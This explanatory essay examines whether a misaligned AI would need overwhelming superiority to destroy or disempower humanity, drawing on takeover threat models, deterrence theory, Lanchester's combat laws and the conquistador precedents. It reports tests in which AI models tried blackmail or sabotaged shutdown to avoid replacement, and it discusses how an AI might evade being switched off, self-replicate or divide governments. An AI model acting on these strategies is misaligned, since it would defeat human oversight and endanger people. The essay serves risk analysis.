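# Would a superintelligent AI need overwhelming military or technological superiority to destroy humanity?

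## What does the claim say, and what counts as destroying humanity?

Since at least the 1960s, some scientists have worried that people might build a machine cleverer than themselves and fail to control it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one until humans fell far behind (Govind Pimpale, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*). In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Expert estimates of that risk range from 0%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the problem (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026, *The Three Main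 Doctrines on the Future of AI*).

The superiority claim is that an AI could destroy humanity only if it were far more powerful than all of humanity combined. Many people who fear a catastrophe rely on this claim when they picture such an AI, and so do many skeptics who reply that no AI will ever be that powerful.

The claim is about an AI's ability to destroy humanity, not its motive. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) breaks the usual argument for alarm into three steps: advanced AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future from humans. She argues that all three have gaps. The superiority claim bears only on the third, so we can grant the first two for the sake of argument and suppose that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and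 would reject. Those goals may require land and electricity that people are using, even if the AI hates no one.

The claim also depends on how intelligent the AI is. A human-level AI is about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual work, and not far beyond people in any of it. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. There is a wide range between the two, and writers don't always say which level they mean. Grace, for instance, uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Amadori and colleagues report that experts expect "superintelligence" to surpass the brightest human minds, or even the combined intelligence of humanity. Anyone who defines superintelligence by this second standard, and then says that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity, has more or less assumed the superiority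 claim instead of arguing for it.

### Two versions of the claim

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees with a "simple model" of takeover that he often encountered in conversation and in his reading. In this model, a new AI appears in a laboratory with very little money and few other resources. To win, it must become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which it could do only with god-like intelligence or technology. Kokotajlo thinks the model is wrong mostly because of what a few hundred Spaniards managed to do in the sixteenth century.

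He has named Grace and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as two of the people he heard this view from. Christiano's written view is more careful. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a dissent in which Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

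That number measures growth from a small starting point, not the margin by which an AI must exceed humanity. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion dollars, which Christiano told a reader would still be a modest fraction of world output. He also said a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He allowed that a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, though he would have been surprised if the world were still so unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. His view is therefore close to the one Kokotajlo reports, with an important exception for a world caught unprepared.

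The milder version of the superiority claim is that the AI needs more power than everyone else combined. The stronger version is that it needs ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much. An attacker with *n* times the power of everyone else combined holds *n*/(*n* + 1) of the total. If *n* is just above 1, it has a bare majority, and its opponents can still do it terrible damage. If *n* is 10, it has 91%, and if *n* is 100, it has 99%.

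The purpose of overwhelming superiority is presumably to win with little loss or risk. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose followers expect the first owner of a superintelligence to have this kind of advantage and be able to neutralize every rival's defences with little loss or risk to itself. Whether an attacker needs to win this way depends on which losses it is willing to accept.

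### Superior in what?

"Power" is a slippery word here, because a lead in intelligence, a lead in weapons and a lead in resources can come apart.

Grace illustrates the difference between intelligence and power by comparing Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent but far more powerful because he draws on what millions of other people discovered, built and organized. An AI could likewise be smarter than any living person without owning anything.

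Greater intelligence also does not immediately produce better weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though, as Grace points out, it had hired the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) says he has heard several times that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. This objection rests on the same idea. It is strong against an AI that must invent its own weapons, but much weaker against one that steals weapons or that a government puts in charge of them.

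Resources, the plainest of the three, include money, factories, computers and soldiers. Christiano's sum falls in this category. A reader of Grace's guide objected to it, arguing that winning doesn't require half of the world economy, since enough resources to overcome the armies of the northern hemisphere might be sufficient. Grace adds that all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people control different copies. Such a total is therefore a poor measure of danger until somebody, or something, can direct all of it toward one goal.

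A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom, thinks that a world conqueror would have to be close to the best at security, engineering, research, running large organizations and communicating, all at once, and finds that very improbable. Kaj Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI might need only one crucial capability, meaning an ability that is dangerous at a high level even if the AI is ordinary in everything else. Which view is right depends partly on what the AI is using its abilities to do, and conquering the world is only one possibility.

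### Four outcomes

Writers on this subject use one phrase for very different events. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* treats humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain us. Amadori and colleagues use the label "extinction doctrine" for a group of forecasts that includes some in which humanity survives, either in the ruins of its civilization or in permanent subjection. They acknowledge that the label is awkward, but defend it on the grounds that extinction is the most common forecast in the group and the other outcomes are about as grave and as hard to undo.

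Treating literal extinction and permanent disempowerment as one outcome is a poor way to ask how strong the attacker must be, because killing people and controlling them require different things. Grouping them is reasonable if the question is how bad things could get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two, and it helps to distinguish two more outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What the attacker must manage | Must it survive and hold power? |
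|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Ten million people or more die; most of humanity may live | One terrible blow, or a way to set off weapons that humans already have | No |
| Collapse of civilization | Governments, trade and industry fail across the world | Damage that outruns repair almost everywhere | No |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer decide their own future or stop the AI, even if they are alive | Defeat or prevent every attempt to remove it, for good | Yes |
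| Extinction | Every human being dies | Reach the last survivors, or leave a world in which none can live | Only until the deaths no longer depend on it |

An AI could reach the loss-of-control row without killing anybody, so an attacker whose power grows would not necessarily move through the rows in order. In one of Sotala's scenarios, humans lose control without a battle. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems, which do the work well and profitably. Eventually the systems make all the decisions, and too much depends on them for anyone to take the decisions back.

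Conversely, an attack could kill billions of people and bring down every state on Earth, yet leave the survivors free because the attacker has perished or cannot rule them. Extinction differs from both outcomes. A conqueror can stop when the other side surrenders, and may even want the population alive and working, but an exterminator also has to kill people on remote islands or in submarines who pose no threat to it. A bigger army is not obviously the right tool for that.

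The phrase "loss of control" can also mislead, because it covers temporary failures. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes that report as concerned with scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. An AI that escaped its overseers for a week, until engineers found it and switched it off, would fit that description, but it would not have achieved the outcome in the table, which has to last.

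### Ruling the world and wrecking it

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. As Grace summarizes his chapter, the holder could use it to create a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. Such domination has to be maintained, and Pimpale's working definition explicitly requires that the holder alone be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* argues that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

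Sotala saw that a decisive strategic advantage is the wrong threshold for anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* considers an AI that launches an attack calculated to destroy human civilization. The attack kills humanity or a large part of it, but the AI doesn't survive either. Because the AI ends up ruling nothing, it never had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, though nearly everyone would call the result a catastrophe.

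To address this, Sotala introduced a second term, "major strategic advantage", for an advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By catastrophic risk, he means a risk of serious harm to well-being on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. This threshold is far lower than world domination or human extinction. Ten million people are roughly one in 800 of those now alive. The thought experiment is not evidence that an AI could carry out such an attack, but it does establish that ruling out an AI takeover would not rule out irreparable harm.

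The early Cold War gives a human example of the same gap. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks, some of them senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll. Pimpale quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale concludes that the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another, depending on what each is willing to do with it. A government that hopes to enjoy its victory must also prevent the enemy's retaliation or be able to survive it. Much of the military superiority that a would-be ruler needs serves that purpose, and an attacker that doesn't care about its own survival can do without that part.

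### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it brings about the result by itself. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary house fire but far from sufficient. Dousing the living room in petrol and lighting it is sufficient but not necessary, because most house fires start in other ways.

The claim is that an AI would need overwhelming superiority to destroy humanity, whereas the best-known arguments for alarm hold that such superiority would be enough. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that start with AI that is vastly more capable and has the wrong goals, and end with the elimination of humanity. Another six, from four speakers, start with a wide gap in intelligence and end with AI that nobody can control. Dario Amodei, the head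 of Anthropic, similarly thinks that advanced AI, which he imagines as a "country of geniuses", would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to (Fortune, 2026). These arguments don't imply that an AI with less superiority would be harmless.

People often confuse the claim that superintelligence would be sufficient to destroy humanity with the claim that it is necessary. When a worried person explains how a superintelligence would win, a sceptic answers that superintelligence is far off or impossible, and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That conclusion follows only if superintelligence is necessary, which the worried person never said. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Showing that a fairly weak AI could kill millions refutes a claim about what is necessary, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be certain to prevail.

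Read strictly, the superiority claim is false for mass death. Sotala points out that whoever is authorized to control a nuclear power's arsenal could trigger a third world war without superhuman intelligence. An AI in the same position could do the same. But a sensible defender of the claim is talking about odds, and means that below a certain level of power the chance of success is too small to worry about. Such a defender can also limit the claim to extinction or lasting control, which is fair as long as they say which outcome they mean and don't switch later.

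Specialists have not settled where the threshold lies, at least for controlling the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would require, and whether a national project could gain that advantage through propaganda and persuasion, without an attack or an economic lead.

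## Why might an AI have to outclass all of humanity?

One argument for a high threshold is that humanity would be hard to beat. More than eight billion people are spread across the world, and nine governments hold nuclear weapons. People might unite against a common threat. They also control the hardware and electricity that an AI runs on, and it is far from obvious that intelligence alone would let an AI take them. Even if an AI might get past any one of these obstacles, defenders of the superiority claim can argue that only something much stronger than humanity could get past all of them.

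### Nuclear weapons and an enemy with no cities

Nuclear weapons allow a weaker country to do so much damage to a stronger one that the stronger one is better off not attacking. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how, during the Cold War, whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the present-day example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk losing a major city.

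Katzke and Futerman's paper is about whether states should race to build a superintelligence. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. According to the paper, this would require two things. First, the advantage would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because if it came gradually, other states could keep up by building their own systems, or attack the project before it finished. Second, the superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Even a vastly superior army wouldn't meet this second condition if enough missiles would still get through to do more damage than victory was worth.

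An attacker that had to stop every warhead in a nuclear arsenal would need to be almost perfectly reliable. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems", meaning nuclear forces that a first strike could not reliably destroy. Suppose a country has 200 warheads on such systems, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of stopping them all (0.99²⁰⁰). For a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. The attacker's odds improve if the warheads share a weakness, such as a single command network, because one success could then disable many of them.

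Experts disagree about whether a superintelligence could neutralize nuclear arsenals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that others worry about an AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon expects countries to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, although AI could spread weapons of mass destruction more widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites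 Coates, who similarly thinks technical conditions make it unlikely that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage from being the only one with powerful AI.

Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about how a superintelligence might defeat humanity to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about a superintelligence, including predictions that it would succeed. It applies much less to an AI only somewhat cleverer than people, and Fearon's doubts look hard to answer for such an AI.

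So far the attacker has been a state with an AI, but a misaligned AI acting for itself is a different sort of attacker. In the simplest model of deterrence, an attacker holds back if *qL* is greater than *G*, where *q* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is what the attacker would lose from retaliation and *G* is what it would gain from the attack. Disarming the other side lowers *q*, but this takes enormous superiority. If an attacker has nothing to lose, *L* is zero, and no threat of retaliation can deter the attacker, even a quite weak one.

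An AI has no cities or citizens to retaliate against. If it has put copies of itself on computers around the world, it may not have a location to strike either. A government that fired at the data centers running those copies would be bombing its own territory or that of a country that had done nothing wrong. The government would also need to know that an AI was responsible.

However, an AI without cities can still have a great deal to lose. Unless it is self-sufficient, it needs power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. If it wants to keep operating, it has nearly as much reason to fear a nuclear war as a government does. Having no cities therefore matters most when the AI doesn't care whether it survives, or when it has already built a base that could outlast the war. Of these two cases, only the second might require considerable strength.

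Even an AI with something to lose might fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from a standard theory of war, in which fighting is costly, so both sides could usually do better by bargaining. War happens when something prevents a bargain. Goldstein thinks information failures are especially likely between humans and AIs, because people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or interpret its workings, and because the two sides would analyze information differently. He also expects commitment problems, since an AI whose abilities are growing quickly may promise to leave humans alone, but humans can't be sure it will keep that promise once it is stronger. His argument concerns AI with broadly human abilities, so it doesn't depend on overwhelming superiority.

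*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the standoff as a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or strike first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Δ is the AI's incentive to seek confrontation. When Δ is zero or more, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone) is for humans to strike and the AI to fight. A nuclear threat helps if it pushes Δ below zero. If it doesn't, the AI will fight because it prefers its chances in a war to cooperating, which can be true even when it is far from sure to win.

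Retaliation is an even weaker obstacle to an AI that wants everyone dead and doesn't mind being destroyed. A nuclear exchange would bring it closer to its goal, though some people might survive.

### Would humanity unite?

An AI would have to overcome humanity's combined strength if every government cooperated against it. Otherwise, it might only have to overcome governments one at a time, or persuade some of them to help it.

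Katzke and Futerman give an example of how governments that understand the danger could still fail to cooperate. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, leading to either the same loss of control or a decisive Chinese military advantage. If the American government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

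They still think cooperation is possible, because they see the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does too. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9.

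How easy cooperation looks depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be more than one half. An AI that wanted to keep humanity divided could try to make governments trust each other less, or make the reward for racing alone look bigger. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world; only one government would have to accept.

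People also have to see a threat before they can unite against it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An AI could make the threat even harder to recognize by hiding its intentions until it is ready. But once an AI had killed millions of people, nobody would dismiss the threat. Humanity's potential to unite therefore offers little protection against a sudden attack, but much more against an AI that must fight for years.

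### The off switch

An AI runs on computers in buildings that people can enter. If people realize it is attacking them, they can cut the power, so it has to defeat them first. Beating the entire world that quickly seems to require overwhelming force.

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene in time (quoted in Critch and Krueger, 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*). Rendall and colleagues go further and call it a fallacy to think we could switch off a superintelligence. Being switched off would frustrate almost any goal it had, so it would try to prevent that. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or talk people into leaving it on.

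There is some evidence that AI systems will try to avoid being replaced or shut down. Amadori and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. They add that the AI systems of 2025 were not capable enough to succeed.

A defender of the superiority claim can accept nearly all of this. If a superintelligence could talk people out of switching it off, that would show that superiority is enough, but not that it is necessary. Critch and Krueger give one reason to think something less could be enough. A virus can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any sense, because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system. Likewise, an AI that was good at copying itself might spread faster than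 people could remove it, even if it was mediocre at everything else.

People might also be unwilling to use the switch once too much depends on AI systems, as in Sotala's scenario of a gradual handover. Amadori and colleagues add that military commanders may feel forced to delegate decisions to AI because they fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes several views, including some writers' hope that AI will always need things that humans supply and that this will preserve human bargaining power. Whether that hope is justified depends on which side could last longer without the other.

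Speed also matters only until the AI can no longer be shut down everywhere. After that, it can take its time. And if it has already started something that will keep killing people without it, switching it off may come too late to help.

### Intelligence and power

Even if people couldn't switch the AI off or threaten it with a bomb, Grace would still doubt that being smarter than people would let it defeat them. The stone-age genius in her example was poor because she had no society to draw on, and an AI in a modern society would face a related limit. An AI twice as smart as any human could buy more of the technology available to everyone else, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good, because even twice one person's contribution is tiny beside what millions of people have built up. It may not even be able to buy more, since people can refuse to pay it or to let it own property, and its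 earnings may go to whoever owns it.

Grace also looks for cases where superior intelligence has overcome other advantages, and finds few. Elephants are smarter than gnats but have not conquered them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the people they represent. Grace also responds to the objection that humans are too similar to each other for such comparisons to reveal much. She notes that the gap between the best and worst human chess players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800.

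These examples show that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but they are a poor guide to what a hostile AI could do. Elephants have never tried to rule gnats, and most people with an IQ of 130 want a comfortable life within the law, so their salaries don't measure how much harm they could do if they wanted to. Grace also notes an exception to her own argument. If the hardest mathematics problem any human can solve is at level 9, the first AI to solve one at level 10 would be only a little better than the best human, yet it would have surpassed all of humanity at mathematics. If some dangerous discovery works the same way, an AI might need only a small lead over the best individual to make it.

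In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan looks, because the world is too unpredictable. They also argue that people can offset much of an AI's advantage by using AI tools with short-term goals. Grace agrees that the fair comparison is with humans who have the latest tools. For example, an AI that makes pictures would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022.

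This objection is strong against a thirty-year master plan for conquest, but weaker against an AI that waits for a good opportunity and takes it, which requires less foresight. The defenders' tools are also AI systems, and they help only if they are working for the defenders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), also computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit an AI's power even as it becomes more capable. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a post quoted by Amadori and colleagues that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. If he is right, an AI could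 be very good at manipulating people without being a superintelligence. Yann LeCun's counterargument, which *Why They Disagree* takes from one of his interviews, is that everyone will have their own AI assistant to block manipulative messages, much as a spam filter blocks spam.

Even if all these writers are right that an AI can't gain power just by thinking on an isolated computer, it doesn't follow that an AI would need more power than everybody else has to destroy humanity. People have done enormous harm with far less. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the influential words of one person at a time of political unrest. Hitler gained control of a state and other people did what he wanted, though he did not outclass humanity at anything. If power comes mainly from position, as Grace suggests, then an AI of ordinary intelligence in the right position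 could be dangerous too.

### Why people who expect disaster stress superiority too

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, write about AI that is too far beyond us for humanity to compete. Amadori and colleagues trace this to a belief about how AI will develop. If AI systems improve each other, as I. J. Good foresaw, a small lead can grow until nobody can catch up. Yudkowsky concluded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI could advance so quickly that people would be unlikely to restrain it by reacting to it. Someone who believes this expects the AI to be vastly superior by the time any fight starts, and so has little reason to study whether a weaker one could win.

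Assuming superintelligence also makes the argument easier, because the writer doesn't have to explain exactly how an AI far cleverer than any human would win. If the AI is weaker, readers can challenge every step of the attack.

Neither reason makes superiority a requirement. In the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" is superintelligent AI. Taken literally, the title means that building a superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. It leaves open whether a less capable AI would be enough too. In a story in the book, one nearly is. An AI named Sable moves against humanity, partly by releasing a disease, before it becomes superintelligent.

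Critch and Krueger read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as arguing that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one *sufficient* for world domination. In his main takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. That describes what a careful AI would do if it could safely wait, not the least it would need.

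Anthropic has come closer to naming a requirement. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, it said its main reason for thinking AI systems did not then pose catastrophic risks was that they lacked many of the necessary capabilities, such as the ability to do novel research or to manipulate large numbers of people effectively. An AI could have both abilities and still be much weaker than humanity as a whole.

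### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans could halt or reverse the change. The second condition must hold even if every person alive suddenly agreed to try. They start from this concept rather than superintelligence because an AI might not need all the abilities in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to be a serious threat.

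They describe several abilities that might make an AI prepotent. It could outperform all the world's scientists and engineers combined, which would be overwhelming technological superiority. But it could also replicate too fast for anyone to intervene, as in the virus example, or manipulate nations into giving up their resources. An AI could therefore be prepotent without being ahead of humanity in most things.

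If "more powerful than humanity" is defined to include anything humanity can't stop, then every prepotent AI is more powerful than humanity. But that definition leaves open how much intelligence, weaponry or wealth the AI needs.

The condition that everyone agrees is also hard to meet. People would disagree about whether the AI was dangerous, and some would profit from it. The AI might therefore do irreparable damage even if a united humanity could easily stop it.

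Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "unsurvivable" if it would leave the Earth in a condition where humans can't live. They think a prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable unless people took great care to prevent it, because humans are fragile. We need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work in space and under the ocean. If an AI keeps changing the planet and nobody can stop it, it may eventually change one of the things we need. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where we would almost certainly die. Taken literally, the comparison is too pessimistic, because the people choosing which AIs to build also need a habitable Earth, and Critch and Krueger themselves say the odds depend on how hard humanity works at safety.

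### Which obstacles protect against extinction?

The threat of nuclear retaliation mainly protects against conquest, since a conqueror wants something left to rule. It deters an AI from trying to exterminate humanity only if the AI needs to survive its own attack. Humanity's numbers and dispersal mainly protect against extermination, because the AI would have to reach even the people who pose no threat to it, whom a conqueror could ignore.

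Human unity matters a great deal against an AI that wants to rule, because the AI must suppress resistance for as long as it rules. Unity does less to prevent extinction if the fatal damage comes before people have had time to organize. An AI that wants to rule must also prevent people from ever shutting it off, while one that wants to exterminate them must prevent this only until the killing can continue without it.

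An AI would need more than intelligence to rule the world or kill everyone in it, because either would require some means of doing harm. But ruling the world takes power over nearly every human institution, while killing everyone might take only one sufficiently terrible weapon.

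## How much stronger must a side be to win a war?

If an AI did have to fight for the world, the outcome would depend on how many fighters could fight at once, as well as on each side's total strength. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations that take this into account, as did M. Osipov in Russia. The equations show how much better a small army's fighters must be to beat a large army. At odds of 100 to 1, that figure can change a hundredfold depending on how the two sides fight.

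### The linear law and the square law

Lanchester's linear law applies to hand-to-hand combat. When two lines of spearmen meet, each man can fight only one opponent at a time. Extra soldiers have to wait their turn, so they prolong the battle without making the enemy lose soldiers any faster. If all the fighters are equally good, both sides lose soldiers at the same rate, and the larger army wins with survivors equal to the initial difference in numbers. An army's strength is therefore its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each fighter.

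*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) explains that the same law applies to artillery firing blindly into an area. A larger army has more guns, but it also gives the enemy's shells more people to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

The square law applies when soldiers aim at particular enemies from a distance and everyone can join in. Extra soldiers now help twice, because they fire more shots and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green fighters, and let *r* and *g* be the number of enemies that each red or green fighter destroys per unit of time. Then

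d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if it starts above zero, and green wins if it starts below. An army's strength is now its effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of its numbers.

If 1,000 attackers face 100,000 defenders, each attacker must be 100 times as effective as a defender under the linear law, and 100² = 10,000 times as effective under the square law, just to fight to a draw in which everyone on both sides dies. To win with 90% of their force intact, the attackers must be 1,000 times as effective under the linear law and about 53,000 times as effective under the square law.

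These square-law figures assume that the defenders all fight together. Suppose they instead arrive in 100 groups of 1,000, one after another. Each group uses up *r* × 1,000² of the attackers' strength, so all the groups together use up 100 times that. The attackers' strength is *g* × 1,000², so they break even if *g* is 100 times *r*. The required advantage falls from 10,000 to 100, and it falls further if the defenders split into smaller groups.

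| How the 100,000 defenders fight | Effectiveness each attacker needs under the square law |
|---|---|
| All together | 10,000 times a defender's |
| 10 groups of 10,000, in turn | 1,000 times |
| 100 groups of 1,000, in turn | 100 times |
| 1,000 groups of 100, in turn | 10 times |
| 10,000 groups of 10, in turn | Equal |

Splitting the enemy into a hundred groups and fighting them one at a time helps an attacker exactly as much as making its own fighters a hundred times better. Humanity's combined power therefore matters only to the extent that humanity fights together. The comparison assumes that the defenders keep arriving in small groups even after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. In a real war they would have an obvious reason to join up, so an attacker would have to win quickly or keep them from trusting each other.

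A small, superior force may also do better than the square law suggests even when its enemies stay together, because they can't all fire at it at once. MacKay models a battle in which the larger side's extra numbers add nothing to its killing power at first, while the smaller side has targets everywhere. If 1,000 attackers fight 100,000 defenders, and each attacker is 1,000 times as effective as a defender, the square law predicts that the attackers will lose. Under MacKay's formula, fewer than 700 defenders remain by the time half the attackers are dead, and the attackers go on to win easily.

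### Real battles

Analysts still use these equations, including for the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). But the equations fit real battles badly. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977), the physicist Janice Fain repeated D. Willard's earlier analysis of land battles from 1618 to 1905, using 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944. Both estimated a number that should be 0 if the square law holds, 1 if the linear law holds, and in between for a mixture. Fain got −0.59, and Willard's estimates ran from −0.27 to −0.87. Taken literally, a negative number means that troops become deadlier as their comrades die. The ratio of forces was not a good predictor of who won in either set of battles.

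Later studies also failed to support Lanchester's laws. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that no basic version fits the daily records of either battle particularly well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejects both the linear and the square law for that campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, including Lucas and Turkes's, none of which established the square law.

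Fain cites a reasonable fit for American casualties on Iwo Jima and suggests that the equations may work better while forces are engaged. MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fit elsewhere, since the model assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and commanders try hard to avoid fighting like that. In Fain's data, for instance, defenders in fortified positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate.

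The figure of 10,000 illustrates how hard it is to fight a united enemy in the open, which is a good reason for a weaker side to avoid such a fight. It is not an estimate of how good an AI's forces would have to be. The equations also don't account for people surrendering or changing sides, and a few hundred Spaniards relied on people doing both.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Kokotajlo uses three European commanders of the early sixteenth century as historical examples. He thinks they show, among other things, that what he calls the "China Argument" measures power the wrong way. According to that argument, China is far more capable than any single person yet can't take over the world, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any person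 to take over.

| Commander | His own troops | Opponents | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 on landing in 1519; about 1,000 at the final siege | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | About two years | Spain took the capital and then the empire |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 on arrival in 1532 | The Inca Empire, which was larger | About a year to take the capital, forty to end resistance | Spain ruled, at first through puppet emperors |
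| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | States and port cities around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | About seven years by Kokotajlo's count | Portugal held many of the main ports |

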